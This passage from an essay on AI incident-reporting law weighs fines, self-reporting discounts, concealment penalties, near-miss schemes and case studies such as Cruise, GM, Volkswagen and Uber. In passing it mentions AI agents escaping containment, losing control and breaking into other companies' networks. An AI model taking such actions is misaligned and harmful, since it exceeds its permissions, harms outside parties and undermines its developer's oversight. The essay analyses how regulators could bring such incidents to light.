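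Everything that reporting costs the company, including the fine, has to fit within the $100 million. If a product delay and bad press would cost $60 million, the reduced fine can't be more than $40 million. If they would cost $150 million, the company will stay silent even if the regulator waives the fine. In that case, the regulator has to raise the penalty for hiding the incident, raise the chance of discovering it, or make reporting less damaging, for example by not delaying a product that had nothing to do with the incident.

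A 50% discount is enough only if the regulator would find at least half of all hidden incidents, and a 75% discount only if it would find at least a quarter. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often too small for this reason.

The discount should shrink as evidence against the company builds up. If the developer could wait for investigators to arrive and still pay only $100 million, staying silent would cost it $20 million on average (0.2 × $100 million). Reporting early would cost five times as much, so no company would do it. An AI law could offer the full discount for a few days after the company discovers an incident, and end it once the regulator asks about the incident or a victim makes it public.

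Getting a company to monitor itself takes a larger penalty discount than getting it to report what it already knows. In the monitoring example, the developer would report each of its six incidents if the penalty per report were at most $30 million, which is 30% of $100 million. But six such penalties total $180 million, so the developer would still save money by not monitoring. If monitoring costs $10 million a year, the penalty per report has to fall to $15 million before the developer prefers to monitor. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, make this point about the cost of environmental audits. A very low penalty also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, so it may be better for the law to require monitoring and keep the penalty per report at $30 million.

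### Why hiding needs its own penalty

An incident can be illegal in itself, for example because the developer ignored its own safety framework. Suppose the penalty for that is $50 million, reporting the incident would cause a delay that costs another $50 million, and the regulator discovers one hidden incident in five. If the law has no separate penalty for hiding an incident, reporting it costs the developer $100 million, while hiding it costs $10 million on average.

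Raising the penalty for the incident makes this worse. With a $500 million penalty, reporting costs $550 million and silence costs $100 million, so the advantage of silence grows from $90 million to $450 million. If politicians respond to an accident by raising the fine, companies may therefore report fewer accidents.

Let *E* be the penalty for the event, *D* the cost of the delay and *H* an additional penalty for hiding. The company reports if *E* + *D* is no more than *p* × (*E* + *H*), so the penalty for hiding has to be at least

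*H* = (*E* + *D*)/*p* − *E*.

In the original example, this is $450 million. Each dollar added to the penalty for the event requires adding four to the penalty for hiding it. If the incident was an accident and the company did nothing wrong, *E* is zero and *H* has to be at least $250 million. A discount can't help then, because there is no fine to reduce.

Other laws already punish failing to report an incident separately from causing it. American law punishes companies for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, apart from any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws make it a crime for a driver to leave the scene of a crash without reporting it, even if someone else caused the crash.

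A separate penalty can also be unfair when a regulator and a company merely disagree about whether an event was reportable. A company that wrote down an honest reason for not reporting the event should be able to use that record in its defence.

### Evidence from pollution and cartels

Since 1995, the EPA, the US environmental regulator, has offered lower fines to companies that report their own violations. Its fines have one part that takes away what the company gained by breaking the law and another that reflects how serious the violation was. A company can avoid the whole second part if it finds the violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days, prevents a repeat and cooperates. If it found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the second part is reduced by 75%.

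By October 1999 about 670 organisations had used the policy, and the EPA called its use widespread. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, the published version of the earlier paper, found that failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5% of self-reported violations, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities of batteries containing sulfuric acid. Three large cases accounted for 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 self-reported violations, so the percentages overstate how many companies behaved this way. But self-reported cases had lower fines even before any discount, which suggests that they were generally minor.

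One likely reason is that the EPA offers no discount for violations that are repeated or may have caused serious harm. An AI law with the same exclusions would probably attract reports of missing paperwork but few reports of escaped agents. It would be better to offer the discount on the concealment penalty even for serious incidents, while still making the company pay for the incident itself and compensate the victims.

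Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* is more positive about self-reporting. It found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and that regulators inspected them less, but only if the facilities had good compliance records. The 2011 version concludes that the lighter enforcement was justified. Because these companies had volunteered, the study can't show that the discount for self-reporting caused the improvement. A regulator can reasonably relax its inspections of a developer that reports its own problems and has a good record, but it shouldn't do so for one that confesses after years of violations.

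Guerrero and Innes examined the effect of state laws on pollution, using data on 93 industries across all 50 states from 1989 to 2003. Laws that kept companies' self-audits out of court lowered toxic emissions by 15.7% in one model and 8.1% in another. Complete immunity for self-reporters raised emissions by 11.7% and 4.5%. Immunity probably removed much of the incentive to prevent violations, and inspections also increased in states that had it. Of the 22 states with immunity, 20 also protected audit documents, so the effects of the two policies are hard to separate. In a state with both, the combined estimates show emissions falling by about 4%.

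The effects of leniency have been much larger in competition law. Since 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess to the US Department of Justice has automatically avoided criminal charges if no investigation was under way. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) studied twenty years of federal cartel cases and estimated that the policy increased the rate at which the government detected cartels by 62% and reduced the rate at which companies formed them by 59%. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so these figures depend on a model of how cartels form and break up. Discoveries rose when the policy began and later fell below their earlier level, which fits the model.

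AI developers would probably respond less strongly than cartel members, because each cartel member has to worry that another will confess first, while a developer may be the only company that knows about its incident. Sometimes another company does know. For example, both Google and the outside laboratory testing its Gemini model could have reported the model's hacks. A law could give the full discount to whichever company reports first and a smaller one to the next. Rewards for whistleblowers create a similar race between a company and its own staff.

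### Required tests and scheduled reports

The simplest way to keep developers from avoiding a test is to require it. In the testing example, a developer that tests and discloses everything loses $14 million compared with one that doesn't test. A regulator can easily notice that a required test report is missing, so a penalty slightly above $14 million would be enough to make the developer run the test. The developer would still hide a bad result unless the expected penalty for hiding it exceeded the $300 million cost of a delay. At a detection probability of 0.2, the fine would have to be more than $1.5 billion. It could be much lower if the law required testing software to send its results straight to the regulator.

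Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if governments could perfectly control how much companies test, but that regulators don't know enough to do this. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

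An AI developer could similarly technically satisfy a testing rule by using an easy version of the test or making a few half-hearted attempts. Testers who don't want to find a dangerous ability often don't find it. The law should therefore set a minimum effort, such as a number of attempts, and require the developer to test a version without safeguards. The regulator could also add one or two unannounced tests each year. It should update the required tests regularly, because developers could learn from a fixed list which dangers they can ignore.

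When a company has to report only after something goes wrong, each report attracts attention, and silence is hard to interpret. If every developer instead submits a monthly count of its incidents, even when the count is zero, submitting a report no longer suggests trouble. A missing report is obvious, and a company can't leave out an incident without making a false statement. The report could also list cancelled tests and the reasons for cancelling them.

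A developer could still copy last month's report without checking whether anything has changed, or bury a serious incident deep in the report. It could also use the monthly schedule as an excuse to delay reporting something urgent. Developers should therefore still send urgent notices separately, and the monthly report should put the most serious incident first. The regulator can check a few reports against the developer's logs each year.

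### Confidential reports of near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, such as an AI agent's attempt to break into another company's network that fails only because a password has changed. Near misses are useful because they show weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. They are also embarrassing, and a company that keeps quiet about one is unlikely to get caught.

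American aviation has had a scheme for this since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report problems to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can punish pilots, generally can't use the reports against them. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify.

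Hochberg recommends that AI developers report near misses as well as incidents to an independent body. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal for a national database from the Future Society, a non-profit. Reporting would be mandatory for serious events and voluntary for near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that such reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part gives a company evidence that it acted reasonably. Both can be right, because the same report can be evidence that a company learned from one near miss and that it ignored a later one.

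Anonymity would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of an incident would usually identify the developer. Protection therefore has to come from separating the body that receives reports from the body that imposes fines, which is harder if the same small group of experts has to staff both.

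Companies could also abuse the scheme by reporting a serious incident as a near miss to gain protection. An event that reached an outside system shouldn't qualify, and a confidential report shouldn't count towards a company's duty to report incidents. Individual employees should be able to use the scheme too, since they may notice near misses that their managers would rather not report.

The number of near-miss reports is a poor measure of safety. A developer with 200 reports may simply be looking harder than one with five. If the regulator inspects the first developer more often because of its reports, that developer will soon file fewer of them.

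### Limits on using reports in court

In 1993, Oregon became one of the first states to protect environmental self-audits from use in court, and many others followed. These laws usually let a company keep its audit report out of civil cases, and sometimes criminal ones, as long as it corrects the violations it finds. The protection doesn't cover information that another law requires the company to report. Supporters argued that without these laws, an audit would show prosecutors where to find a company's violations.

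A company could hide its most damaging facts by putting them in a protected document and then refusing to discuss them. If OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach had been the only record of the attack, and the law had kept that report out of court, Hugging Face would have had trouble proving its losses. The EPA opposed the broader state laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back enforcement powers from states that adopted them.

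Aviation law also bars courts from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a lawsuit for damages, but lets them use the facts its investigators collected. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's written analysis of why a near miss happened and what its engineers should have done differently, while leaving logs, alerts and test results available as evidence. The protection should end if the developer doesn't fix the problem, and should never apply to a report the developer knew was false.

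## What penalties for concealment have done in practice

No frontier developer is publicly known to have paid a fine for concealment under an AI law. The closest case involves a driverless car collision.

### The Cruise robotaxi collision

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The department issues California's permits for driverless cars.

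The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day.

Cruise's spoken summary to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, left out the dragging, and the part of the video showing the dragging didn't play. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise then omitted it from a written report too, although NHTSA's rules specifically required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that same day but didn't correct the report, even when it filed another one ten days after the accident.

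The DMV's order says its officials saw a video that ended at the taxi's first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the whole video or tried to, and that bad internet connections had spoiled three of the meetings. A staff member of the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), which regulates paid rides, declared that on 3 October Cruise's representative did not mention the dragging or offer any video.

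Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead officials in the briefings. Staff had expected the video to show officials what had happened. Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report, not the briefings, so it doesn't strictly contradict the firm's finding, but it makes an innocent explanation for the whole episode harder to believe.

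| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms |

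The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. SFist (2024) reported that the pedestrian's settlement was between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000, and the commission asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the resulting $112,500 was the most the commission could charge.

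The suspension came three weeks after the crash and hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise soon stopped all its driving nationwide, even with human drivers on board. Its chief executive and much of its senior staff left, and it laid off about a quarter of its workforce, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. NHTSA noted that Cruise also amended four other crash reports, so the investigation improved the records of those crashes too.

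In December 2024 GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016. Mathews (2024), in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, reported that GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. GM expected to save $1 billion a year, so the three fines together came to less than one day of the expected savings. GM also recorded $0.5 billion in charges for the decision.

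Concealment alone did not destroy Cruise. GM was already losing money on it, and had resumed testing in several cities before giving up. But the suspension stopped Cruise from carrying paying passengers in its main market while its rivals kept operating, and competition was one of GM's reasons for leaving. The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so it might have suspended Cruise even if the company had been honest.

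The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The suspension took effect immediately, and asking for a hearing did not delay it. An AI regulator has no equivalent power over a developer that can run a model internally without a permit.

### Two carmakers that hid defects

GM had already been penalized for concealment once. The ignition switch in some of its cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. By spring 2012 GM staff knew the defect could keep airbags from working, but the company waited about 20 months to tell NHTSA, although a rule required it to report within five working days. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

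The defect came to light largely because the parents of a woman who died in one of the cars sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. GM began recalling cars in February 2014.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the legal maximum at the time and about two hours of the company's revenue. In the criminal case, GM admitted failing to disclose the defect to its regulator and customers, forfeited $900 million, and accepted an independent monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. Prosecutors charged no individual employees, though GM dismissed 15.

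GM then recalled about 30 million vehicles in 2014, many for unrelated defects, which suggests the scandal made it much more willing to disclose problems. But nine years later its subsidiary Cruise gave the same regulator an incomplete account of a serious accident. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely ran itself, which may explain why it hadn't learned the same lesson. A regulator shouldn't assume that a penalty changes how every part of a large company behaves.

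Volkswagen paid more than any other company discussed here. In January 2017 it agreed to $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties for software that cheated emissions tests. It pleaded guilty to three crimes, one of which was obstruction of justice, because about 40 employees had destroyed documents during the investigation. The $4.3 billion included a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, which the court accepted although the sentencing guidelines suggested at least $17 billion.

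Volkswagen's emissions scandal eventually cost more than €30 billion, and fines were a small part of that. An American settlement worth up to $14.7 billion went mainly toward buying back cars and reducing pollution, and German prosecutors added a €1 billion fine in 2018. American courts sentenced an engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years, and in 2025 a German court convicted four more former employees.

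Even so, Volkswagen sold more cars in 2016 than any other manufacturer. The prospect of fines had not made it confess, but it did so after regulators threatened to hold back its next models. In the Cruise case too, the power to keep cars off the road had an effect that the prospect of fines did not.

### Uber's security chief

In late 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had testified to the FTC ten days before he learned of the new breach. He hid the theft from the FTC and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

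The breach stayed secret for about a year. Uber's new chief executive then learned the truth, disclosed the breach in November 2017 and dismissed Sullivan. Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and British, Dutch and French regulators fined it about €1.4 million in total. The FTC tightened its settlement with the company but imposed no fine.

In 2022 federal prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber, partly because its new management had come forward and cooperated. This resembles a discount for self-reporting, although Uber came forward only after its management changed.

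A jury convicted Sullivan that October of obstructing the FTC and of hiding a crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The judge warned that others in his position should expect prison in future. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

The case shows that prosecutors can hold an executive personally responsible when the documents are clear enough. It also shows that blame is likely to fall on someone below the chief executive. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, had heard about the breach from Sullivan but was not charged.

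### Misleading or obstructing the European Commission

When Facebook sought approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match the accounts of people who used both services. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this.

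In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million, or about $122 million, for falsely saying during the review of its WhatsApp acquisition that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The fine added roughly 0.6% to the deal's announced price of $19 billion. If the false statement had been necessary to win approval, the fine would have been far too small to deter it. But the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and would have approved the deal anyway. Facebook said its errors were unintentional, accepted the fine and kept WhatsApp.

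The possibility of losing the approval would have been a better deterrent. EU law lets the Commission revoke a merger decision that is based on incorrect information for which a company is responsible. The Commission couldn't use that power here because the decision didn't depend on the false statement.

The Commission's fine on X, formerly Twitter, is the closest precedent for penalizing a refusal of access. EU law requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. X's terms barred researchers from collecting this data independently, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for this and two other violations involving its paid verification badges and advertisement archive. Reportedly, €40 million of the fine was for withholding data.

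The decision came two years after the Commission opened its investigation, and X has challenged it in court. The Trump administration reacted angrily and later that month barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. Most frontier developers are also American, so a large EU fine on one of them could bring similar retaliation. A legal maximum of 3% of turnover deters less if developers expect political pressure to keep the actual fine well below it.

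### Fines as a share of revenue

| Company | Penalty | Revenue in the year before | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 2017 | $4.3 billion | About $240 billion | 1.8% |
| General Motors, 2015 | $900 million | About $156 billion | 0.6% |
| Uber, 2018 | $148 million | About $8 billion | 1.9% |
| Facebook, 2017 | About $122 million | About $28 billion | 0.4% |

None of these penalties reached 3% of a year's revenue, the EU's maximum fine for AI developers. A fine that large would be severe by past standards but might still be too small to deter concealment that is hard to detect. In the Volkswagen and GM cases, most of the money was punishment or compensation for the underlying danger as well as for concealing it, so the penalty for concealment alone was smaller.

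### How much companies lose in reputation

Fines may matter less if customers and investors punish dishonest companies anyway. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 American companies that faced federal enforcement for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. It measured how far each company's shares fell as the news came out, subtracted the legal penalties and the part of the fall that only corrected an inflated price, and attributed the rest to lost reputation.

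For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation, about 7.5 times the legal penalties. The reputation figure is the loss left over after other explanations are accounted for, so it also includes the effect of any bad news about the business that investors learned at the same time.

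In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found a similar result in a smaller sample of listed British companies, with reputational losses nearly nine times the fines. These losses were easier to measure because British regulators announced a case only after deciding the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine together instead of through months of leaks.

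Within that average, companies that had wronged their customers or investors lost much more than the fine, while those that had harmed third parties suffered no clear reputational loss. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) had found much the same for 478 violations by American companies. The companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost them, so little or none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

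These findings make sense if people stop dealing with a company because they fear being cheated themselves. A polluting factory's customers still get the product they paid for. An AI agent that breaks into another firm's servers also harms outsiders, and the developer's customers may still be happy with its chatbot. For that kind of incident, pollution is probably a better guide than accounting fraud, and a legislature shouldn't count on the market to multiply a small fine by eight or nine.

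A dominant AI developer has other protection. Customers who have built their software around its models would need time and money to switch, and few alternatives are of similar quality. Several leading developers had containment failures in 2026, so a customer who left one might have found the same problem at another.

Reputation should matter more when a developer hides something that directly affects its customers, such as the theft of their data or a bad safety result for a product they use. Hospitals and banks have to trust a supplier whose systems they can't fully inspect, and Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that depended more on such trust. A developer in a competitive part of the market could therefore lose far more from damage to its reputation than from any fine.

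The ratios also don't mean that doubling a fine would double the reputational loss, because customers react mainly to what the company did. If a state fined a developer $1 million for hiding a serious danger, the scandal could cost the developer a hundred times that amount or almost nothing, depending on who was in danger and whether they could switch to a competitor.

### Penalties under AI laws so far

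By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or under a state frontier AI law. Of the state laws, only California's has taken effect.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers for only four months, and its public enforcement so far consists of information requests. Mätzler describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which the AI Office may learn of cases that companies have not disclosed. The lack of fines is weak evidence about whether the law will work, since the Commission took about nine months to fine Facebook after WhatsApp changed its terms, and two years to fine X.

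California has moved faster, though with older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

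The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of refusing to give investigators details of every incident it knew about. The state says it received mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court has not yet tested these claims.

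In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while the company's public reports in September added only six incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the 80 may have been trivial. But if the figure is right, the investigation revealed far more cases than OpenAI had volunteered, and investigators still lack the details to judge how serious they were.

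The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This could lead to much larger penalties. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. Courts can find many violations when a company misleads many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. That total came from counting the company's misleading communications separately. A similar count against OpenAI would require proving that its statements about safety were misleading, which is harder than proving that it missed a reporting deadline.

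Other accusations have not led to penalties either. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including on loss of control. Action News Jax reported that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT.

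### What the cases cannot show

Every company described here was caught. A developer that successfully hid an incident would not appear in any list of cases, and neither would one that reported an incident because it feared the penalty. Collecting more cases therefore can't show how often penalties deter concealment.

Undiscovered cases of concealment probably differ from the known ones. The Cruise collision happened on a public street and injured someone, outside researchers could test a Volkswagen, and WhatsApp had to announce its new terms. An AI agent that misbehaves only inside its developer's network leaves no such evidence for outsiders.

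The effect of a fine is also hard to isolate because fines rarely come alone. GM faced a criminal investigation, lawsuits, hearings in Congress and a recall at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the $900 million contributed to its new openness. Changes in the law are hard to assess for the same reason. Congress tripled the maximum fine for hiding car defects to $105 million in 2015, but the GM scandal had already frightened the whole industry into more recalls. A rise in reporting after 2015 could have come from either the higher maximum or the scandal.

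Better evidence requires rules that change at different times in otherwise similar places. American states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches in different years, and *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used those differences to estimate the laws' effect. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. This is evidence that a duty to disclose can have an effect, but it doesn't show how much the size of the penalty for ignoring that duty matters.

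AI law is unlikely to provide a comparison like that soon. There are only a few frontier developers, most of them operate in every state, and a company can't easily hide an incident from New York while reporting it to California. A regulator could learn more by tracking the share of known incidents that companies failed to report, and checking whether it changes when penalties or inspections do.
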